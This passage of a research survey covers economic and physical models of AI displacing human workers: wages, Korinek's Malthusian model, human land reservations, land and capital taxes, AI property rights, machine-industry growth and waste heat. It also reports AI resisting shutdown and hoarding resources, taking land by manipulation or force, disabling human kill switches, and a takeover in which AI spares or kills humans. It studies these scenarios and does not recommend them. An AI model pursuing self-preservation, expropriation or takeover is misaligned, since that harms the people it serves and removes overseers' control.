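Several models from 2026 examine who would still earn a wage. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates how easily machines must be able to replace workers before more AI lowers wages, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the cost of workers relative to machines leads firms to use about 3% more machines per worker. In the model, AI lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3, but it reduces labour's share of income at any elasticity above 1. Between those two values, workers earn more while their share shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Machines that could replace people perfectly would be far above both thresholds.

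In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that automation could stop by itself if workers became too poor to save and invest, but only in its early stages. During those stages, workers' savings pay for some of the new machines, so very fast automation can undermine its own funding. Later, the income from machines may be enough to pay for all further automation, and workers' poverty would no longer limit it. They call this stage breakaway.

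Edhan and Hellman also find that total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay could therefore look healthy in official statistics while most people earned nothing. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which wages fall both for people who are good at coordinating others, who move into teams of AI systems and keep their jobs, and for people whose strength is doing the work itself, who lose theirs.

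Near-term models don't establish whether wages could eventually fall below subsistence. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030 and assumes that only cognitive work is automated, so displaced workers can still look for jobs in other occupations.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would reply that people can keep working even if machines are better at everything. Smith (2024) argues this in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* using the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that everyone gains if each producer does the work for which they give up the least. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

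To see how much this guarantees, suppose there are only two goods, meals and repairs. The person has no farm and can grow very little food in her garden.

| | Meals per day | or repairs per day | What one repair costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 | 2 meals |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 meal |

The machine is far better at both making meals and doing repairs. But the person gives up only one meal for each repair, while the machine gives up two, so repairs are her comparative advantage. If machines produce most of both goods, their costs set the price, and a repair sells for two meals. Trading repairs for food gets her two meals a day instead of one, but she still starves if she needs three to survive.

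If a machine could instead produce 200 meals a day, a repair would sell for four meals and she'd be fine. But comparative advantage ensures only that she does no worse than the one meal she could produce on her own. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise points out that nothing in economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people can have a comparative advantage and still see their wages collapse.

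The guarantee is worth much more to someone with land. A family that can feed itself from its own farm can refuse any trade that would leave it hungry. Restrepo's island example relies on the same reasoning, and both arguments fail if people lose the land.

Smith's case for high wages also depends on the claim that limits on computing power will keep AI too valuable to use in many jobs. In one example, a unit of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Matching her work takes a fifth of a unit, which could have earned $400 in engineering, so she keeps her job. But if computing power were so plentiful that an extra unit earned only $100 in any use, replacing her would cost $20, and she couldn't charge much more than that.

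Smith replies that a richer society would want more AI, so the value of its best uses would keep rising. This prediction about demand may be true, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. The value of a unit of computing power levels off above zero in Restrepo's model but keeps falling in Hanson's.

Smith also accepts that the argument fails if AI and people compete for the same resources. Only AI needs computer chips, but people need energy too, and AI owners could bid up its price until people could no longer afford fuel or food. Smith thinks most governments would prevent this and that the cost of chip factories may limit AI long before energy does. When *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* was republished in 2026, its new introduction described the loss of land and energy, rather than jobs, as the real economic danger and called for some kind of limit on data centres.

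### Living without a wage

People can survive when wages fall below subsistence if they have other income or support. Children and most pensioners already live without earning a wage. Barnett stresses that people could live comfortably after AGI on dividends, welfare payments or charity, and is broadly optimistic that they would. In Hanson's model, people's consumption can rise rapidly while wages collapse, as long as they keep a constant share of the capital. *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with Hanson, describes a future in which machines vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist, while humans consume far more than they need to survive.

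But if these other sources failed, people would have no living wage to fall back on. Barnett doesn't rule out people eventually losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

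## Economic models of machines and people competing for land and energy

Models of wages usually hold the human population constant, so they leave out deaths from poverty. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, built a model in which the numbers of people and machines both depend on what each can afford. His model is the most direct economic theory of how displacement could cause human extinction.

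### People and machines under the same rules

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops the usual distinction in economics between people as consumers and machines as investments. Korinek later told the Darden School of Business that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, but the basic economic function is the same. Both use up resources and supply labour, and both multiply when they get more than subsistence and dwindle when they get less. For a machine, subsistence means the cost of power, repairs and eventual replacement.

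In the simplest version, people and machines share one fixed factor, such as land or energy, and produce a single good:

Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is again output, and T is the fixed factor, which here is land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity, and α is the share of output that landowners receive as rent. As in Barnett's model, the work of people and machines adds up, so a machine ten times as productive as a person can replace ten people.

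In an example with invented numbers, α is 0.3 and T is 1. A person's productivity is 1, a machine's is 10, and each needs 1 unit of output to keep going. One unit of people could represent a billion.

Without machines, people multiply until they consume everything they produce. That happens when the population, Lₕ, equals output, Lₕ⁰·⁷, so the land supports 1 unit of people. They receive 0.7 in wages and 0.3 in rent.

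Now add machines, and suppose that people own all the land:

1. Let N be the total amount of labour, counting each machine as ten people. A person's wage is then 0.7 / N⁰·³, and a machine earns ten times as much.
2. It pays to add machines until a machine earns only its upkeep of 1. At that point N⁰·³ = 7, which makes N about 656.
3. Output is 656⁰·⁷, or about 93.7. The landowners' 30% comes to 28.1.
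4. A person's wage is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1, so each unit of people needs another 0.9 from rent. The rent supports 28.1 / 0.9, or about 31 units of people.

If machines own all the land instead, they spend the rent on more machines too:

1. Machines multiply until their upkeep takes the whole output, so Lₘ = (10Lₘ)⁰·⁷. This gives about 215 machines.
2. N is now about 2,154, and N⁰·³ is 10.
3. A person's wage is 0.7 / 10 = 0.07, or 7% of subsistence. People have no other income, so none survive.

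People can avoid this by owning about 1.5% of the land, because the total rent is about 64 and the original unit of people needs 0.93 on top of its wages.

| | People | Machines | A person's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| People own all the land | 31 | 62 | 0.10 |
| People own 1.5% of the land | 1 | 212 | 0.07 |
| Machines own all the land | 0 | 215 | 0.07 |

The people who own everything are much better off with machines than without them, while the people who own nothing die out. If machines were 100 times as productive as people, land rents would be so much higher that the original population could live on the rent from only 0.007% of the land.

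In this model, landless people can die even if machines are no more productive than they are. If machines also had a productivity of 1 and owned all the land, a person's wage would be 0.7, which is still below subsistence. Landowners who spend all their rent on multiplying always push wages below subsistence, and the same would happen to a landless family among human landowners who had many children.

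Extra land or energy wouldn't save the landless either, because it would raise their wage only until the number of machines had grown to match. If T doubles, the number of machines eventually doubles too, and the wage returns to 0.07.

The 1.5% figure is probably too optimistic, because the model has only one good, and land yields 215 times as much of it with machines as with people alone. That may be possible for computing, but no farm could increase its harvest that much. If better farming could only triple the harvest, the original population would need a third of the land.

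### Three exceptions

Korinek also considers a general version with many goods, in which machine productivity grows without end. The value of human labour and the number of humans then both go to zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

1. People own everything, and machines hold no property.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that human goods require.
3. Human labour remains essential to at least one good that machines cannot do without.

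Machines still depend on people's physical labour. One essential job that only people could do would be enough to protect them, provided that machines could not find a way around it. But if Restrepo is right that machines will eventually do all the work essential for growth, this protection will not last.

Machines may not always need the same resources as people, but they already use electricity and take up land. A machine economy in space might leave farmland alone, but one on Earth would do so only if using the land for anything else were unprofitable.

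The remaining condition is ownership, and Korinek's version is stricter than human survival requires. In the example, people survive with 1.5% of the land while machines own the rest. The human population falls to zero only if people lose nearly all their land, so the extinction result needs an explanation of how they would lose it.

Human ownership would not protect everyone, though. The 31 units of people in the example survive because the rent is spread evenly among them. If one family owned all the land and kept the rent, everybody else would have a wage of at most 0.1 and would starve, leaving that family as the only surviving humans.

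Korinek rejects the common objection that an economy needs human customers, because machine industries can buy from each other, as in Critch's account of industrial dehumanization. In a more recent talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he describes a possible economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

The model gives no dates. How fast people die out depends on how their numbers respond to poverty, which Korinek leaves unspecified, and on how quickly machines improve and acquire land.

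### How the race would unfold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and the Nobel laureate economist Joseph Stiglitz describe how the present economy could lead to that outcome. In this part of the paper, which they call speculative, most people do well at first.

At first, AI systems mostly need things that people have little use for, such as silicon. People with the wrong skills lose income, but humanity as a whole gains from cheaper goods and from trade with very productive machines. Anyone who owns something that AI systems need does especially well.

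The machines then pull ahead because they get better at producing things and cheaper to reproduce. Computing power per dollar had been doubling about every two years, while the food and shelter needed to raise a child had hardly changed. As machines multiply, they compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what ordinary people can pay.

Eventually people's real income falls so low that the population shrinks. Korinek and Stiglitz don't think this requires starvation, since couples might have fewer children because they can't afford more. People also wouldn't necessarily keep working for tiny wages. Employers know that someone who can't buy enough food can't work properly, so many people would have no job at all.

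Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a version in which rich people use technology to enhance their own intelligence. The enhanced could outcompete everyone else for resources, just as machines could. That would be a catastrophe for most people, but not extinction if the enhanced still count as human.

### A reservation for humans

To prevent the decline, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation". People already own land and other fixed factors. If the law prohibited them from transferring these to AI systems, they could keep using them however high the price went. People use energy up, so they would also need a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Another option is an income that rises with the prices of land and energy.

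The prohibition is necessary because people would be tempted to sell their land. AI systems may be more patient than people, and they may also earn more from the same land. Suppose a plot brings in $1,000 a year. To a family that discounts the future at 5% a year, that income is worth $20,000. To an AI system that discounts it at 2%, it is worth $50,000. Both would accept a price of $35,000, but if the family spends the money, its grandchildren will have neither the land nor the means to buy it back.

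Selling land is much less dangerous for a family that puts the money into something equally secure and profitable. The ban mainly protects people who would spend the money or invest it badly, and their descendants. It would also have to cover loans, or a lender could take the land when a borrower failed to pay.

A reservation has to include people who own nothing today, or it would protect landowners while everyone else lost the ability to buy food. Land that could be set aside is still cheap in some places. Pasture in Montana costs around $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house buys about 450 acres.

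*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) examines a similar idea for money. In one example, two people and an AI system share a single unit of wealth, and whoever has it must spend it on somebody's services. The AI system offers by far the best services but always buys from itself, so money that reaches it never comes back. Each person therefore does best to keep buying from the other. This keeps money in human hands without a law, but it doesn't provide the land people need to grow food.

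### Taxing the rent

Korinek and Stiglitz also show that a land tax could leave everyone better off. If land limits growth, the benefits of automation go to landowners as rent. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing wages or profits can discourage work or investment. The government can therefore give the revenue from a land tax to people who have lost their wages without shrinking the economy.

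In the example above, the total rent rises from 0.3 without machines to about 64 with them. A tax of about 1.5% on this rent would feed the original population and still leave the landowners with more than 200 times as much rent as before.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think land taxes would not be enough to limit inequality. They point out that nobody will want to own land if the tax on it exceeds the rent. Only about 5% of the world's income still goes to natural resources, and that share could stay low for a long time, which limits what a land tax can raise.

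A 5% share of output could be plenty for survival. If the economy grew to 100 times its current size and the population stayed the same, that share would average five times today's income per person.

However, income protects people only if it buys enough food. Korinek argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages will probably fall faster than energy prices, and that producing food takes a lot of energy. Wages would then buy less food, and so would a fixed cash payment if food prices rose. To keep people alive, a government would have to raise the payment with food prices or provide food directly.

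Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital, but investors can move their capital to countries with lower taxes. If investments earn 100% a year, an investor with equal amounts in two countries can have twice as much in the one with lower taxes after a year by redirecting new investment. A country that attracted capital this way might also become too powerful for the others to punish. Trammell and Patel conclude that the tax would need strong international cooperation. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes their case for the tax and their prediction that labour's share of income will go to zero. That debate is mostly about inequality, though, and people can survive in an extremely unequal world.

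### Who would own the machines

Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up belonging to those who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save the most. Today about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and the richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported equipment with cheap labour.

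Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that this leaves out the most obvious savers, AI systems. If they can own property, those instructed to grow their wealth will eventually own almost everything. Suppose that all capital earns 10% a year, people spend a fifth of their earnings, and AI systems reinvest all of theirs. AI systems that start with 1% of the capital will own half of it after about 250 years and 99% after about 500.

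This doesn't have to make anyone poor if the economy can keep growing. People's wealth in this example grows by 8% a year throughout, so they lose influence but not income. But if wealth consists mainly of land, people end up with 1% of the land, slightly less than the original population needed in the earlier example.

People could lose their share much faster than that. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares humanity to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. New fortunes came from factories and railways, but it was hard to know in advance which of these to invest in. Investors today also have to choose, because they cannot buy a stake in every start-up. If AI systems understand the new economy better than people do, they will get the best investments.

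One commenter answered that people would have no such disadvantage if their own AI systems served them faithfully. It would be as if aristocrats with a given share of the capital had also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Another noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. The first reply matters more because it suggests that whether people keep their capital depends largely on whether AI systems do what their owners want.

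AI systems could control resources without legally owning them. A company can own land while an AI system makes all the company's decisions, and shareholders may have little say in how the company spends its profits. Korinek regards large technology companies as early examples of artificial agents for this reason. Human shareholders can still buy food, though, as long as they receive dividends.

Paying AI systems wages would not automatically make them landowners. When people own all the land in Korinek's model, each machine earns exactly enough to cover its upkeep. He notes that such machines could be called "emancipated but broke". A later version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), lists other ways they could acquire land: an initial gift of property, faster accumulation through productivity or patience, and means outside the market, such as manipulation or force.

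### Would property rights hold?

A reservation protects people only if AI systems respect it, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge. They note that the people who enforced property rights in the past were not always the most intelligent, and that humans could threaten to switch off the computers that AI systems run on. But if the gap in intelligence became too large, humans might be no more able to defend their property against AI systems than a two-year-old is against adults.

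Still, a two-year-old can own a house. She keeps it because adults enforce the law on her behalf, even if they have never met her. Weak owners can be safe when the strong have reasons to protect them, so the question is whether AI systems would have such reasons.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks AI systems would respect human property if they owned property themselves. He compares this to the other 49 American states leaving Alaska its wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, even though they could change the law to take it and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because confiscation on such a scale would destroy confidence in everybody else's property. An AI system that helped to rob humans would similarly risk being robbed next. He argues that this would hold even if human labour were worthless.

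Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib make a similar recommendation in *AI Rights for Human Safety* but focus on trade. They argue that under current law humans and AI systems would each do best to disable or destroy the other. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, both sides would gain more from repeated trade.

These proposals conflict with Korinek's condition that machines hold no property. Humans could still survive under them if people also had land they could not sell. But that protection would depend on two rules at once, since AI systems with strong property rights could buy the land if the ban on sales ended.

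Assadi accepts that his argument fails in some situations. A single dominant AI system would have no partners to frighten by taking human property. A group of AI systems that could coordinate almost perfectly wouldn't need property rights to avoid conflict with each other. And a powerful AI society that met humanity suddenly, with no shared laws or institutions, would have less to lose by taking human property. He considers these cases fairly unlikely and gives a 5–10% chance that AI improves its own software explosively, which is one way a dominant system could emerge.

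Mowshowitz doubts that AI systems would spare humans' property for fear of losing their own next. They could agree to respect each other's property and take only the humans' share, just as governments have often robbed particular groups while leaving others alone. This seems a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because "human" is an unusually clear category and AI systems could be confident that a rule against human property would not extend to them.

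Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep political power through their ability to cause damage, even when they are no longer useful as workers. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that the biological weapons they mention would mainly endanger people, and that a state run by machines might respond by reducing the dangerous population. He also argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists who assume secure property make hidden assumptions about who has power.

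A less violent way of keeping control would be to give people more direct power over the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare several proposals:

- **Universal basic income:** The government pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only through their votes.
- **A sovereign wealth fund:** The government owns shares in companies and pays out the dividends, even if the companies move abroad.
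- **Universal basic capital:** People own the shares themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- **Basic capital with kill switches:** Each person can also physically shut down some valuable equipment, much as workers can strike.

Trammell and Ho recognise that kill switches may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous. The switches would also have to keep working against machines with a strong interest in disabling them. But Trammell and Ho caution against assuming that people without economic power must lose their income. Every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

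That is good evidence that governments don't abandon everyone who stops producing, but weaker evidence about a world in which no humans produce anything, because today's pensioners can vote, have working relatives and live under governments that still need human taxpayers. But support would be far cheaper in a vastly richer economy. Mowshowitz is very pessimistic about people staying in control, but agrees that if they did, a very small tax would support everyone.

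### Do machines multiply for their own sake?

In Korinek's model, machines that own land spend everything they get on more machines. By contrast, a company today buys another robot if its owners expect to profit, and they may prefer to spend the profit on a house or a holiday. If people own the machines, the number of machines depends on what those people want, and some of the land will go to their food and homes.

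Korinek and Stiglitz expect otherwise because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. An AI system whose goal is to prove theorems can use more computers, and it can't prove any if somebody switches it off. It might therefore try to preserve itself and accumulate resources even if nobody gave it those aims. This argument applies to AI systems that pursue open-ended goals on their own behalf, and much less to a system that does what its owner asks and then stops.

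Machines could also multiply without having any such goal. The survey *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant machines" tend to produce more than one copy for each original. If buyers cannot reliably tell these from normal machines, the market fails to direct resources to where they are most useful.

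*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the resources that AI systems use for their own ends as a leak, because people can no longer consume or invest them. A large enough leak shrinks the economy's useful capital. But there is also a stable outcome in which output grows fast enough to cover both the machines' use and much higher human consumption, so a fast-growing economy could sustain a small leak.

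*AI Agent Economics* (2026) provides some early experimental evidence on whether AI agents look after themselves. The agents needed energy to keep operating, and they produced things, traded and negotiated over resources without economic instructions. This suggests that they can respond sensibly to scarcity. It doesn't show that they would seek to multiply, and the experimenters had built the need for energy into the environment.

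Rapid growth in the number of AI systems need not harm people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that range from purely self-directed types to types that do more for human population growth. The number of people determines which type reproduces fastest, and AI numbers grow without limit in every case. If the fastest-growing type ever helps people by more than a certain amount, human numbers start to grow too. This favours helpful types even more, and both populations then grow forever, but only because land and energy never run out in the model.

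## Physical calculations of what a machine economy would take

In the economic models, people go hungry when machines outbid them for scarce land and energy. Whether that could happen on Earth depends on how much of both there is, how little people can live on, and how fast a machine economy could grow. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of each.

### Energy, sunlight and food

World energy supply was just over 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. Other estimates are slightly higher, so 20 TW is a convenient round number.

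| | Terawatts |
|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people | 0.8 |
| World energy use | 20 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion |

Korinek and Stiglitz write in a footnote that people use about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. On these figures the share is nearer 0.01%, or about 0.04% even counting only the sunlight over land. Energy use therefore has about ten times as much room to grow as they suggest, but at 10% growth a year that extra room would last only 24 years.

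A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people run on about 0.8 TW. That is 0.16% of what a machine economy would use at 25 times today's energy consumption. A million people would be enough to prevent extinction, at least for a while, and they would need 100 megawatts, about a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

But people can't eat electricity, and crops turn very little sunlight into food. The world's cropland receives roughly 3,000 TW of sunlight and supplies most of that 0.8 TW of food energy. For now, feeding people therefore depends mainly on land.

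### Farmland and solar panels

Farms cover about 48 million square kilometres, nearly a third of the Earth's land. About a third of this farmland is cropland and the rest is pasture.

A solar farm produces around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and counting the gaps between panels. Meeting all of today's energy use this way would take 2 million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. Covering all farmland with solar panels would yield 480 TW, or 24 times today's use. Deserts and other barren land could provide up to another 280 TW, and a machine economy would probably build on much of that land first.

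People could also manage with far less farmland than they have now. At a typical yield of 3.5 tonnes, a hectare of wheat contains enough energy to feed about 16 people for a year. On wheat alone, eight billion people would need 5 million square kilometres, about a tenth of present farmland, and a million people would need an area smaller than Singapore. A healthy diet takes more land, but there is clearly space for people alongside a machine economy several times the size of today's economy.

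Even if there is enough space to grow food, it may be used for something else. In the story by Critch and Tsimerman, people starve after solar panels become more profitable than crops. A hectare of solar panels already brings in far more revenue than a hectare of wheat: about $26,000 a year with electricity at $30 a megawatt-hour, compared with $700 with wheat at $200 a tonne. Most of the $26,000 goes on building and running the solar farm, but developers can often still outbid farmers for a site.

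Solar panels haven't replaced the world's crops because they would meet demand for electricity long before they covered all the farmland. A machine economy that always had a use for more power would remove that limit. If growing wheat then had to earn as much per hectare as generating electricity, the land to feed one person would cost up to about $1,600 a year, more than the entire income of many of the world's poorest people. At that price, the land to feed all 8 billion people would cost about $13 trillion a year, which is roughly a tenth of present world output but less than half a percent of the output of an economy 25 times as large. People without an income could therefore starve even though the economy could easily afford to feed them.

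### How fast machine industry could grow

World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, it would take almost 190 years to reach 24 times its present level. Machines that build more machines might increase it that much far sooner.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast a machine economy could grow from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reinvesting its own products.

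On that basis, physical output could double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would double in well under two years, or closer to two without fossil fuels. The calculation assumes no new technology. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories are also of little use when nobody is available to work in them. An economy that can build its workers too would avoid this labor shortage, and it would double every 20 months even if it devoted half its output to consumption.

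Growth would be slower in the first few years because the robots and automated factories don't exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every one to two years, it would reach 24 times today's level about nine to eleven years after the boom began. More people might work in factories during the boom, so displacement could follow a period of strong demand for human labour.

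Robot production is an early bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint slowly and accurately, currently limits humanoid production to around 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise.

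Binder also argues that even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1% of output. Binder adds that if machines could do all but one task in 20, displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. That seems right for jobs that most people can learn, but less so for rare skills such as running the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Binder expects countries that hold back to fall behind, so regulation could slow the expansion but not easily stop it.

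The yearly doubling is an estimate of what production methods would permit. The tables show how much steel a factory needs, but not whether it would get planning permission or whether its owners would spend their profits on consumption instead of reinvesting them. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, an interview about this work, the estimate remains roughly a doubling a year even with heavy regulation.

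Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for much faster growth, with industry doubling every week. The last stage of the industrial explosion they describe is atomically precise manufacturing, or building products atom by atom. No such industry exists, so the evidence for a yearly doubling is much better.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A machine economy that ran on nuclear power would need little land, but it would warm the planet even if it emitted no greenhouse gases.

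The Earth's surface measures about 510 trillion square metres, so releasing 510 TW of heat, about 25 times present energy use, would add 1 watt per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that today's waste heat adds only 0.04 watts per square metre. The total human effect on the Earth's energy balance, mostly from greenhouse gases, was about 3.1 watts per square metre in 2025, according to IGCC, a regular scientific update on indicators of global climate change.

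The table shows how long energy use would take to cause several levels of heating if it grew at a constant rate from 20 TW.

| Added heat per square metre | Energy use compared with today | At 10% a year | At 30% a year | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 watt | 25 times | 34 years | 12 years | 5 years |
| 3.1 watts (equal to today's human effect) | 79 times | 46 years | 17 years | 6 years |
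| 20 watts (about 6°C of warming) | 520 times | 66 years | 24 years | 9 years |
| 24–50 watts (runaway greenhouse) | 610–1,300 times | 67–75 years | 24–27 years | 9–10 years |

The 6°C figure comes from Balbi and Lingam's simple formula for the balance between incoming and outgoing energy. They cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans.

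In a runaway greenhouse, water evaporates and the vapour traps more heat, which evaporates more water, until the surface is far too hot for people. Abbot and Malani (2025) report in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* that climate models reach this point with between 10% and just over 21% more sunlight, equivalent to the 24–50 watts in the table. This range is so close to the 6°C row because Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour, so they expect it to understate the warming.

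Solar power adds less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. With perfect panels, the extra heat would be at most 30% of the energy they collected. A more realistic black panel, which turns a fifth of the light into electricity, adds about 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity when placed on desert that used to reflect 30% of the light. A nuclear plant releases about three units, so using solar power instead would delay the problem by about one doubling of energy use.

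The economy can also grow faster than its energy use. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has grown sixfold since the Energy Institute's review first appeared, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold. Abbot and Malani calculate that output per unit of energy rose by about 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and the population stayed constant, income per person could rise by 1.2% a year with no increase in energy use.

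This improvement could postpone the limit by centuries or remove it if the economy grew slowly, but at 30% growth a year it would delay reaching the first row of the table by less than a year. AI might improve efficiency much faster than people have, but an economy that mainly builds more factories and robots has fewer ways to save energy than one that shifts to entertainment and other services.

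Heat on this scale could kill most people, and a runaway greenhouse would kill everyone outside sealed and cooled shelters. But people or machines would have to keep expanding industry as the planet became unlivable. Human owners would have an obvious reason to stop, although each country would get all the benefit of its own factories and suffer only part of the damage. Machines would also have reason to avoid extreme heat, which makes electronics harder to cool, but they would have less reason to stop at 6°C of warming.

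### Moving industry into space

Abbot and Malani point out that the heat limit would not apply if industry moved off the planet, even if people stayed behind. The main obstacle would be building a complete industry there, with its own mines, factories and repair shops. Energy would be less of a problem, because a rocket burns perhaps 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into low orbit, and a solar panel that produces 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much per kilogram in about two months.

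Expansion into space would probably come too late to relieve the early pressure on land, because the existing mines, power stations and factories are all on Earth and a fast-growing economy would expand them first. If the economy doubled every year, its waste heat would reach 1 watt per square metre in only about five years.

A large enough economy in space could also threaten the Earth. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, so machines that had left the Earth might still use it. According to the physics blog Do the Math, energy use growing at even 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years, provided construction could keep up. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors that captured all the sunlight, would leave the Earth dark and frozen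 unless its builders left a gap or sent some light back.

### Who would pay to keep people alive?

The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so machines collecting solar energy in space would lose very little energy by letting that light through. Some people conclude that superintelligent machines would have no reason to take it.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that machines can't be expected to leave Earth its sunlight just because it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would lose the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune by giving you $77, but you shouldn't expect the money. People couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because to outbid the machines they would have to use it to make something the machines valued more than what the machines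 could make with it.

An AI system that values human survival at a millionth of everything else it could achieve would easily spare people if doing so took a billionth of its resources. A system that places no value on human survival would not give up any resources to spare them.

Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires AI systems that care nothing, or almost nothing, about people, and at least one powerful system that always has a use for more energy. He argues that companies will keep replacing their AI systems with more persistent ones, because persistence solves hard problems and makes money. He mentions an OpenAI model that was supposed to break into a computer. The computer failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and got the answer anyway. This is good evidence that the model persists at a task, but weaker evidence that it would seek resources without limit.

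Commenters on another version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, objected to the comparison with Arnault. They argued that people would be asking to keep something they already had, more like the founder of a small company asking for a modest pension after a hostile takeover. One commenter also noted that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity. But another pointed out that a system might care about people a little and still not enough to save them. If machines were taking the Earth apart, a system willing to pay only $1 for a person's survival wouldn't buy that person a space habitat.

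Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the most detailed estimate of what machines would lose by keeping people alive. It assumes that AI systems have already seized power against their developers' wishes, which goes well beyond displacement. Keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' expansion by less than a month. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies would move out of reach in that time, but the machines would lose well under a billionth of their eventual resources.

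A very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to keep them alive. Redwood Research considers such a concern about 85% likely but says it might not help if the AI systems are too impatient to accept even a short delay, are racing each other, or neglect to act on such a minor wish. Its overall guess is that, if AI took over, industrial expansion would have a 15% chance of killing everyone. Even systems that kept people alive might do so in shelters while they boiled the oceans, since preserving the Earth would require a greater sacrifice than preserving its inhabitants.

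The estimate of a billionth applies to machines that expect to spread across the universe. An economy confined to Earth would have to give up far more to spare people. If it limited its waste heat to 1 watt per square metre instead of the 24 it could reach, it would lose about 96% of the energy it could use. The most dangerous time for people might therefore be when industry is already enormous but has not yet moved into space.

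In *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. He writes that it could use the Sun's energy and also burn living things for fuel. That fuel would add very little, since all living things together contain about as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth in a day and a half. His stronger argument is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, so the first might have reason to get rid of them.

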